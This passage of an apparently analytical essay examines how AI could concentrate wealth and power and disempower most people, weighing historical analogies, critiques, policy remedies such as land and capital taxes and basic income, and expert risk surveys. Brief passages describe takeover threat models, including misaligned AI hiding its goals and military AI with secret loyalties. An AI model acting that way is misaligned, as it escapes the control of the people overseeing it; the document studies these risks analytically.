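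The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers in places such as Australia mainly wanted land, so they removed the people who lived on it. Colonisers who wanted workers usually exploited the population but had a reason to keep it alive. AI's owners would resemble the settlers if they needed resources such as land but no labour.

Other parts of the comparison fit badly. Infectious diseases caused much of the population loss in the Americas, and colonised people had no vote in the states that conquered them. The loss of power was also not always permanent. Most colonies in Africa and Asia, where the original population remained a large majority, became independent within a few decades of the Second World War. Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia are still small minorities in states that others founded. Kulveit and colleagues use North American indigenous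 cultures as an example of relative disempowerment, because these cultures produce a lot of art and have new ways to share it but remain marginal in the wider society.

### Drift and seizure

Nobody in these accounts has to plan the outcome. A deliberate seizure of power is a different danger, though it could also leave a few people in charge. 80,000 Hours describes how a small group could use AI to take over a government. Military AI systems might obey one official instead of the law, their makers might have given them secret loyalties, or an attacker might hack them. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies today, partly because plotters need many people to cooperate.

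A seizure of power has identifiable culprits and probably breaks the law, so judges and officers can recognise it and refuse to take part. Drift consists mostly of legal decisions, such as buying software or closing an office, and there may never be a moment when anyone feels obliged to resist. Drift could therefore happen even in a country whose army is fully protected against a coup. The two can also combine, because concentrated wealth makes a seizure easier, and people who have seized a government can use it to get richer.

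80,000 Hours adds that people who want more power have an incentive to confuse everyone else. They could hide what their AI systems can do, or sell AI advisers that subtly favour the company selling them. The organisation acknowledges that researchers have studied this less than the other dangers and don't know how well such persuasion would work.

### What gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that barely resists its slide towards disaster, with feedback loops that all make things worse. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise, which can slow a technology down or change its direction. Just as customers can ruin a healthy bank because they believe it will fail, people who expect AI to disempower them may act early enough to prevent it. He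 calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI a "social singularity", which could come before AI has transformed anything.

Jedlička's historical examples come from England, where the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived, and the government crushed both movements. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the Swing Riots became more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The riots had this effect because they frightened people who already had power. Parliament extended the vote the following year, though not to the labourers.

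In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But the writers won while the studios still needed them. Their success is good evidence that the public would not be passive in the early stages, but little evidence of what would happen once studios could make popular films without writers.

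Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. Disempowerment would have to overcome all these differences to become global, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. They answer that cautious countries would fall behind. If one country automated fully and grew by 18 per cent a year while its neighbour grew by 2, the ratio between their economies would increase 18-fold in 20 years. This gap would be dangerous if the richer country were aggressive, but many small countries are safe beside much larger ones.

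He concedes that resistance might make things worse, because a government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also thinks a country could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. His critique therefore makes an uninterrupted, gradual loss of power less likely, but it doesn't rule out a permanent loss of power.

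Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that AI could give a few organisations disproportionate power, but say that this concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They say that anyone who predicts either must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They add that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will.

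80,000 Hours gives several reasons why people who lost power might never regain it. Strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the work and fighting. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If one power controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it. All of these reasons depend on AI being extremely capable and staying reliably under its owners' control, and the last also requires world domination, so they don't apply to a country where automation has merely halved the labour share of income.

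Sienicki and Sienicki set the right standard for saying that disempowerment would be permanent, but it is too strict as a test of whether to worry, because nobody can prove that a loss is irreversible until it is too late to prevent it. The risk of permanent loss depends heavily on whether the different means of correction would fail together. If there were five and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, all of them would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all depended on the government needing its people, the figure could be close to 50 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues in effect claim, in their feedback argument, that the failures would have a common cause.

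### Which means of correction would still work?

The table gives rough judgements of how effective each means of correction would remain as automation advanced. These judgements are inferences from these arguments and cases, since no country has gone through the later stages of automation.

| | Firms need most workers | AI does most office work, people do most physical work | Machines do nearly all work, including policing |
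|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | Strong | Strong, if voters act in time | Depend on who controls the machines |
| **Strikes** | Strong | Weak in offices, strong in ports and power stations | Almost useless |
| **Courts** | Strong | Strong but slow | Depend on who enforces rulings |
| **Revolt** | Costly but credible | Credible while soldiers are human | Very weak |
| **Rivalry among elites** | Helps ordinary people when rivals need them | Same | Limits each owner, may not help anyone else |

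Voters could do the most in the middle stage, when the losses would be obvious and officials would still be human. But voters might not see the danger in time. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, while only 28 per cent expected a major effect on themselves. Elections are also infrequent, and an economy growing by 18 per cent a year would almost double during one American presidential term.

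Some workers' strikes would stay effective longer than others'. In Korinek and Suh's model, the last tasks left to humans are extremely valuable just before wages collapse. A few thousand electricians or chip engineers might then be able to stop the whole economy by striking. They could use this power to demand an income for everyone, or accept very high pay for themselves until machines replaced them too.

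Courts protect property as well as people, so they could side with the owners of concentrated wealth or with those who have lost out. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and the tax returned only after a constitutional amendment in 1913. If output grew by 18 per cent a year, it would increase almost twentyfold during an 18-year delay. Judges also have no police of their own, so a ruling against a powerful company or president works only if somebody else carries it out.

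A revolt can succeed without defeating the army if the soldiers refuse to fight, as the tsar's soldiers did. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that possibility. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. Automating police and armies would therefore do more to make a loss of power permanent than automating offices. A government with human soldiers would still have to worry about millions of unemployed people, many of them the soldiers' own relatives.

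Rivalry among the powerful might outlast other checks on power. 80,000 Hours points out that most of today's powerful people would lose out if one small group took control, so they have good reason to resist. Ownership also doesn't guarantee permanent power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its enormous head start.

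Rivals for power help the rest of the population only when they need its support. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave the vote to many urban working men, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Two AI companies competing for control of a country's power stations would have no such reason to help the unemployed, unless elections still decided which company won.

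## Policies that could break the chain

A government can intervene when a developer first asks for a grid connection, before anyone has lost a wage. If a data centre reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40, the utility has already built lines and power stations for the rest, and other customers may have to pay for them. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that makes new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative and some may have moved to states with looser rules, so the drop doesn't prove that households saved money. Virginia's regulator has approved a similar rule for Dominion Energy's largest customers, but it doesn't start until 2027.

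A tariff like this recovers the cost of equipment, but it can't stop data centres from outbidding households when fuel itself is scarce. Developers can also avoid it by generating power on site, though households then don't pay for lines to the data centres. The tariff has to be in place before the utility builds anything, because afterwards somebody must pay for what it built.

Governments can also stop approving data centres for a while. Texas paused approvals in August 2026, too recently for any effect on household bills to show. In Dublin, the Irish grid operator stopped offering most new connections around the start of 2022, yet data centres' share of the country's electricity rose from 18 per cent that year to 22 per cent in 2024, because existing sites kept growing into capacity they had already contracted. A pause therefore works slowly, and developers can build elsewhere in the meantime,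 but it does give a utility time to catch up with demand.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of proposals, describes a much more ambitious limit. Countries would agree to cap the total production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build it, and pay the revenue to their citizens as a dividend. Because companies would need a permit before building, the cap would be harder to evade than a tax on finished machines. Noah Smith hopes that scarce computing power will preserve human jobs, and a cap would keep it scarce without using up land. However, a large country could stay out and grow faster. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could at least count the chips, but countries would have to reach the agreement before most of the hardware exists.

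### Who owns the companies

Competition policy can reduce the profits that AI companies earn from being hard to replace. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest stronger antitrust enforcement, changes to patent rules and more public research whose returns go to the public. They add that taxing these profits heavily and spending the money on low-skilled workers might help those workers more than lower prices would. A government can't do both in full, because it can't tax profits that competition has eliminated.

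Enforcement is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025, including a ban on exclusive deals for Google's Gemini AI app. The leading AI company can change many times in five years. Rules that apply in advance, such as a right to move one's data from one personal agent to another, would work faster, and they are easier to pass before millions of people depend on a single company. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, add that the biggest technology firms sell worldwide, while their home countries' authorities have too little incentive to keep the market competitive for foreigners.

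A government could instead own part of the companies. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. Korinek and Stiglitz justify sharing in the returns on the grounds that private AI companies built on research the public had paid for. A government with a large stake in one company may protect it from rivals and safety rules. Norway's oil fund avoids most of this problem by owning about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, spread over thousands of companies. But a fund that buys shares after investors have come to expect an AI boom pays a price that already reflects the boom. It gets a bargain only if it buys before then or if the law makes companies hand over the shares.

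Companies could also promise to share extreme profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which a firm might agree to give away a fifth of any profit above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, far above what any company has ever earned. Signing therefore costs almost nothing today, but no firm would sign once it expected to pay.

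Companies can renegotiate such windfall commitments before they pay out. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That may turn out to be a good exchange, but a contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to drop.

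### Why a tax on land is different

A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on wages discourages work and a tax on machines discourages people from building them. In the first section's example, the owner of the field beside the railway station earns £50,000 a year from parking but would accept £2,000. If the government takes £40,000, he still has £10,000 and good reason to keep the car park open. He can't pass the tax on to commuters, because they were already paying as much as they were willing to. Just as many people park there, and the government has £40,000 to give to someone else.

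Korinek and Stiglitz consider a world of machine workers, where the owners of land and other resources in fixed supply eventually receive the gains from progress. The government can collect those gains without reducing production and use them to compensate workers, leaving nobody worse off than before.

The tax could be small. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital cut the wage to 63 per cent of its old level and multiplied rents by 63. If total income was originally 100, with 60 going to wages and 10 to rents, workers lose 22 and landowners' income rises from 10 to 631. A 3.5 per cent tax on rents would make up the lost pay and leave landowners with about 61 times their original income.

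The same reasoning applies to machines and buildings that existed before AI made them more valuable, since a tax can't undo past investment. When machines doubled the supply of labour in the earlier table, owners of existing capital gained 0.206 and workers lost 0.145. The government could take 0.145 from the owners to cover the workers' loss, and the owners would still be 0.061 ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that old capital is hard to separate from new in practice. Investors surprised by one such tax will also expect another and invest less.

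Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such transfers would be efficient as well as fair. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured themselves against losing their wages, and the winners would now be paying those who lost them. Nobody could buy this insurance because it would have had to exist before anyone had thought of AI, but taxes and transfers can serve the same purpose.

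The main objection to relying on a land tax is that it would raise too little. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't collect more than the resources earn without making them worthless to own, and that these earnings are at most 5 per cent of the world's income. If the share were the same in the United States, taxing away all of these earnings would pay each American about $4,400 a year. It is also hard to separate the value of a farm's soil from the value of its irrigation system.

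But this tax raises the most money when land is scarce. In the earlier case where firms could hardly do without land, landowners received 92 per cent of all income. A land tax would therefore help with scarcity but do little about the inequality that could arise long before it. The tax would be easier to introduce early, while AI's owners hold little of the land. Homeowners would also resist it, so the law would probably need to exempt an ordinary plot.

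### Rights that nobody can sell

Korinek and Stiglitz also propose a policy for a more distant future in which AI systems own property and compete with people for resources. If the law forbade people to transfer the land they own to AI systems, they could go on living from it however expensive it became. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, the government could pay them an income regularly adjusted to the prices of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz compare the result to a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

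The ban on selling is there because people would be tempted to sell, like the farmer in the earlier example. The US government imposed a similar ban when it began dividing tribal land into individual plots for Native American owners in 1887. As officials lifted the ban, Native Americans lost land through sales and unpaid taxes, and by 1934 they had lost about two-thirds of what had been allotted.

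An owner who can't sell is also stuck with her plot, even if it's in the wrong place. Letting her rent it out for a year at a time would solve most of this, as long as she couldn't sign away the rent for decades or borrow against it. She would then benefit from rising prices instead of suffering from them. The worry that the rights depend on powerful AI systems respecting property law, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote, is much harder to answer. The rights would also have to exist before people sold their land, because buying it back later at the new price might be impossible.

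### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit. In the earlier example, a rich family saves 90 per cent of its income and an ordinary one saves 60. At a return of 20 per cent, the rich family's wealth grows by 18 per cent a year and the ordinary family's by 12. A yearly tax of about 5 per cent on the rich family's wealth would stop the gap from widening.

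A tax on spending would amount to roughly the same thing, they argue, because owners eventually consume what they invest. But owners could wait for a government with lower rates, and would meanwhile keep the machines and the power that goes with them.

A capital tax would slow growth more under full automation than it does today, because growth would then come from investment alone. If the tax led people to save 80 per cent of their income instead of 90, growth at the same return would fall from 18 to 16 per cent a year. After 20 years the economy would be 19 times its original size instead of 27. Trammell and Patel accept this loss. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other capital taxes do.

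Albrecht's doubts about unlimited accumulation also apply here. If returns fall until investors stop adding capital, inequality levels off and there is less need for such a drastic tax. A heavy tax could do harm while firms still need workers, because wages recover faster when investment is high. The economic case for taxing capital gets stronger as automation advances, but the owners may by then be powerful enough to block the tax. Parliament could pass the tax early, at a low rate that rises automatically as labour's share of income falls. The owners would then have to get the law repealed, which is usually harder than blocking a new one.

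Trammell and Patel think taxing wealth would become politically easier in some ways. Once nobody's work matters to production, a government no longer has to let people keep high incomes to encourage effort, and the public tends to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They expect the ease of moving capital abroad to be the bigger obstacle.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises taxes. She can't move a factory, but she can build the next one in the other country. If her capital earns 5 per cent a year and she reinvests all the earnings in the low-tax country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take at most a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters or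 space.

Other governments can now punish a tax haven without losing much, because its real economy is small. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others and become too strong to punish. A global tax would have to be in place before that happened. The closest existing measure is the 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals that about 140 countries agreed to in 2021. In early 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions, which is discouraging because most of the leading AI firms are American.

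Governments could tax sales instead, since a company that moves its data centre abroad still has customers in Britain. Korinek and colleagues want international rules that let each country tax digital transactions within its borders, and one proposal in Growiec and colleagues' survey would make firms contribute shares to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales. This gives even a small country some bargaining power. That power shrinks if ordinary people lose their incomes, because companies that mostly sell to one another don't need them as customers.

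### What a basic income would buy

Korinek (2022) argues that if wages fall far, avoiding "mass misery" will require either widespread ownership of capital or government benefits. The simplest benefit is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Experiments have generally found that it reduces work only slightly, according to Growiec and colleagues, though no country has permanently adopted one. Experiments with temporary payments can't show what people would do if they could count on the money for life.

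The cost of a fixed payment to everyone, as a share of output, depends mostly on growth. If output per person is 100 and everyone receives 25, the payment takes a quarter of output, about the share that all American taxes take now. If output per person grows to 1,000, the same payment takes 2.5 per cent.

The payment would be hardest to fund in the early years. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Even if the economy had grown by 18 per cent a year until then, a payment of 25 would still take 15 per cent of output. Paying only people who have lost their income would cost much less at first, but the cost would rise as more people lost theirs.

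Rising land prices can also erode a basic income, as they eroded the £30,000 benefit in the earlier example. Suppose the recipient spends 20 on ordinary goods and 5 on land and energy, including what goes into her food and rent. Output then grows tenfold, and land and energy become ten times as expensive while other prices stay the same. The same purchases now cost her 70 instead of 25.

| How the government sets the payment | Payment | Share of output | What it buys, compared with before |
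|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 25 | 25 | 2.5% | 36% |
| It follows the cost of what recipients buy | 70 | 7% | 100% |
| It follows output per person | 250 | 25% | 3.6 times as much |

An ordinary price index might not help, because it reflects what the average household buys. If rich households spend most of their money on machine-made goods that keep getting cheaper, the index could fall while the recipient's costs rise.

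Seven per cent of output is still affordable. The share would be much higher if firms could hardly do without land. In that case, described earlier, output became 9 times as large and rents 84 times as high. If energy prices rose as much as rents, the recipient's old purchases would cost 440, or 49 per cent of output. Taxes on landowners could still pay for this, since landowners would receive nearly all the income, but few other taxes could. The original law should therefore include the rule for adjusting the payment. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

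In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) study the case in which all national income goes to the owners of capital, and they favour a tax-funded basic income. A basic income would not replace everything people get from a job. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that subsidising jobs might be better for as long as people find meaning in them. Korinek also sees a case for encouraging work if it keeps society connected or politically stable, but expects that providing those benefits in other ways would be better in the long run.

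### Giving people capital instead of cash

A government can pay people an income from a fund it owns instead of from taxes. The World Economic Forum's *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality* (2016) argues that a basic income is legitimate only if it comes from returns on capital, because otherwise the state is "taxing Jill to pay Jack". *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, calls for everyone to own a stake in AI. Growiec and colleagues prefer this approach in theory because a share of capital income automatically keeps up with the economy.

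To pay everyone a quarter of output per person today, when capital earns 40 per cent of income, a fund would have to own more than 60 per cent of all capital. That is not feasible. If output grew tenfold and capital's share of income rose to 70 per cent, a fund could pay the same amount with 3.6 per cent of all capital. It would need about 10 per cent to cover the higher cost of 70 in the table. These figures assume that the fund earns the average return, which would be difficult if the best investments were in private companies.

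People must not be able to sell their stakes. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling large companies. A public fund that keeps the shares prevents this, but politicians can spend its income on something else. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the legislature has since used much of the fund's income to pay for state government. The dividend has survived because voters like it, which is a good reason to start paying one while voters can still influence policy.

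### Would growth be enough?

Some economists think ordinary taxes and fast growth would solve most of the problem. Alex Tabarrok's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) compares total labour income after ten years with what it would have been without AI, assuming growth of 2 per cent a year and a labour share of 60 per cent. The last row of the table applies his method to a case he doesn't calculate.

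| Scenario | Yearly growth | Labour share after 10 years | Transfer needed, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Heavy displacement, modest growth | 3% | 30% | 24% |

The third row is surprising because workers lose most of their share, but the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been. Tabarrok says the United States could fund much of the transfer by replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6 per cent of GDP, with a consumption tax. He agrees that redistribution would be very difficult if labour's share collapsed without fast growth, as in the last row.

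Tabarrok's 5.3 per cent also treats workers as a single group, though he acknowledges that individual workers could lose heavily. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that as AI improves, the wages of people essential to building it rise faster than GDP, while the wages of people it replaces fall. Suppose that in Tabarrok's third scenario three-quarters of workers lose all their pay and the rest earn all the remaining wages. Giving the losers what they would have earned without AI would take 21 per cent of output, about four times his figure. Some of that could come from the workers who had done well, but they would have to agree to pay it.

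It is also unclear whether the government would still have enough revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new jobs and advises against changing the tax base. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that if AI can do nearly all work, revenue from taxes on labour could largely disappear just when people most need help. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15. If labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 30, output has to grow by 23 per cent to bring in the same revenue. That would take a little over two years at 10 per cent annual growth and more than ten at 2 per cent.

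ITIF's advice fits what has happened so far, since AI has displaced relatively few workers. But relying on growth requires no new law, so a government might find out that growth wasn't enough only after the owners had become hard to tax. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) are more cautious. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, they examine how several combinations of productivity growth, inequality, job loss and a higher capital share would affect US federal debt.

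### The same policies in different futures

Growiec and colleagues compare the main options using a model in which production needs both hardware and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. If some essential tasks still require people, their work stays scarce and well paid. If AI can do every task, companies can copy its software onto every available chip, so hardware becomes the scarce part and its owners receive nearly all income. The table gives their conclusions, which assume the government pays out each tax's revenue as a basic income.

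| Policy | In the short run | If people are still needed for some tasks | If machines can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use (a "token tax") | May reduce inequality more than a capital tax | Effect fades | Effect fades |
| Consumption tax | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps, but may fail if AI uses much of output itself |
| Land and energy taxes | Raise little | Help somewhat | Help somewhat, perhaps much like a capital tax |
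| Capital tax or hardware permits | Reduce income inequality | Keep working if payments follow capital income | Keep working if payments follow capital income |
| Universal basic capital | Spreads both ownership and income | Same | Its size decides how equal incomes are |

The token tax fades only if software becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing. If a few companies kept software expensive, the tax would continue to raise money. The results for land and energy are also tentative, because the model includes neither. Nor does it estimate how large any tax would need to be. The strongest conclusion is that a lasting policy has to apply to whatever remains scarce, which is hardware in this model and land in Korinek and Stiglitz's.

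Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems own a growing part of the economy. Inequality among people might then fall, because nearly everyone would be missing out on the same gains. For a single country's taxpayers, it makes little difference whether the income goes to autonomous machines or to foreign shareholders, but many poor countries could lose income to foreign shareholders much sooner. Korinek and colleagues note that a government can tax the people in its country who gain and compensate those who lose, but payments between countries are voluntary and small. A country that loses its call-centre and clothing exports to machines in Texas can't tax those machines, and its people will have less money to spend on anything it can tax.

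## How the scenario compares with other long-run risks

Governments considering these policies also face other dangers. The two tables compare five of them with the worst version of the scenario, in which most people permanently lose their income and influence. "Misaligned" AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. All the entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | What must go wrong | Who must intend it | Speed | Visible warning |
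|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated wealth and scarce resources** | AI replaces most work, few people own it, and politics doesn't correct this | Nobody | Years to decades | Plenty, but open to other explanations |
| **Takeover by misaligned AI** | Very capable AI pursues the wrong goals and people can't stop it | No human | Days to decades | Perhaps little, if the AI hides its goals |
| **Seizure of power by a small group** | The group controls enough AI to do without other people's help | The group | Days to years | Some, if insiders talk |
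| **Engineered pandemic** | A dangerous germ gets out and spreads | An attacker, or nobody if a laboratory leaks | Weeks to months | Little before the first cases |
| **Nuclear war** | A crisis or false alarm leads to a launch, then to more | A few leaders | Minutes to days, then years of famine | Often a crisis, but only minutes for missiles |
| **Climate change** | Countries keep emitting greenhouse gases | Nobody | Decades to centuries | Abundant |

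| Risk | People harmed | Chance of recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated wealth and scarce resources** | Billions, though not all would go hungry | Good early, poor once machines do the policing | Good on inequality today, mostly models after that |
| **Takeover by misaligned AI** | Possibly everyone | None after extinction, otherwise very poor | Theory and tests of current systems |
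| **Seizure of power by a small group** | One country or the whole world | Better if strong rivals remain | Many past coups, none with AI armies |
| **Engineered pandemic** | Millions to billions | Good if enough people survive | Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents |
| **Nuclear war** | Millions to billions | Probably good, but slow | Two bombings, weapons tests and climate models |
| **Climate change** | Billions, to very different degrees | Slow, because warming lasts for centuries | Very strong on warming, weaker on social collapse |

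Climate change resembles the scenario most closely, because in both the damage comes from millions of ordinary decisions to buy, sell and invest. But cheaper technology can help limit climate change. Solar panels, for example, became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, which gave many companies a financial reason to stop burning coal. Cheaper AI, by contrast, gives companies more reason to replace workers, which makes the scenario's early steps more likely.

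Chin classifies attacks with biological or nuclear weapons as intentional acts that lead directly to deaths. Police and intelligence agencies can therefore look for a culprit, whereas they have none to look for when wages fall. Nuclear war fits this description less well than a terrorist attack does, because it could start by accident. In 1983 Soviet equipment wrongly showed American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide that it was a false alarm.

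A slow danger gives people time to react, but they may not use it. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. A falling labour share of income is also harder to interpret than a rising temperature, because it can have several causes besides AI.

### Deaths and recovery

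Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe, as catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered. The survivors gained because landowners needed their scarce labor, and wages in England rose steeply over the next century. In the AI scenario, there would be as many people as before, but their work would be worth less. This could be harder to recover from than a plague, even if it killed far fewer people.

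Nuclear war could kill billions of people but seems unlikely to cause permanent loss. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Yet in *The Precipice* Ord put the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at only 1 in 1,000. He gave the same figure for climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. These were personal guesses, and he gave no separate figure for concentrated wealth.

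A seizure of power can kill on a similar scale within one country. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A Vietnamese invasion ended their rule, but if a group controlled the whole world, there would be no outside country left to overthrow it.

The evidence for each of these dangers is best for the early steps. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a ten-point scale to score how feasible AI models' laboratory instructions are. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, scores for work with bacteria passed the institute's threshold of five in 2025 and were close to nine by 2026. Someone with good instructions would still have to do much more to make a working weapon, and more again to cause a pandemic. The evidence for the scenario is also weaker for the later steps, because no government has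 yet stopped needing its people's work.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to rank risks from AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

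The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

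One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it. It ranked fourth for average severity, only 0.02 points behind three risks that tied for first.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
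| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The margin of error for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, so its exact place in the ranking means little. The experts' estimate for AI that pursues its own goals was almost the same, at about 17 per cent. They also expected pragmatic efforts to help less against power centralisation than against the other risks in the table. One of them wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse this.

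Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic efforts, and three of them are parts of the scenario: power centralisation, inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and environmental harm (12 per cent). Combining these figures would not give a probability for the whole scenario, because the experts judged each risk separately and the same events could cause several of them.

The 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years covers some outcomes much milder than lasting poverty or dictatorship, because the study set a low threshold. It counted a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something like "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of what the United States produces in a year. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers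 each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would qualify, even if the world as a whole was flourishing. Another supported a rating one level below catastrophic by describing AI start-ups that go bust because large companies squeeze them out. Nobody knows how much of the 18 per cent the milder outcomes account for.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Only 80 of the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study claimed expertise in power centralisation, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than most. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, attendees gave an average estimate of about 50 per cent for extinction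 or severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16 per cent.

### Concern is not probability

In the Delphi study, all the experts were also asked which three risks concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. These figures are shares of experts and don't directly measure how likely a catastrophe is. Rankings for concern and severity can differ widely. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity.

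In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 71 per cent said that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. Few of them can have thought the two would kill the same number of people. Inequality can deserve great concern because it is very likely, and an engineered virus because it would be so deadly.

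In September 2026, AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers, which they had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results from 1,580 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average rose less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

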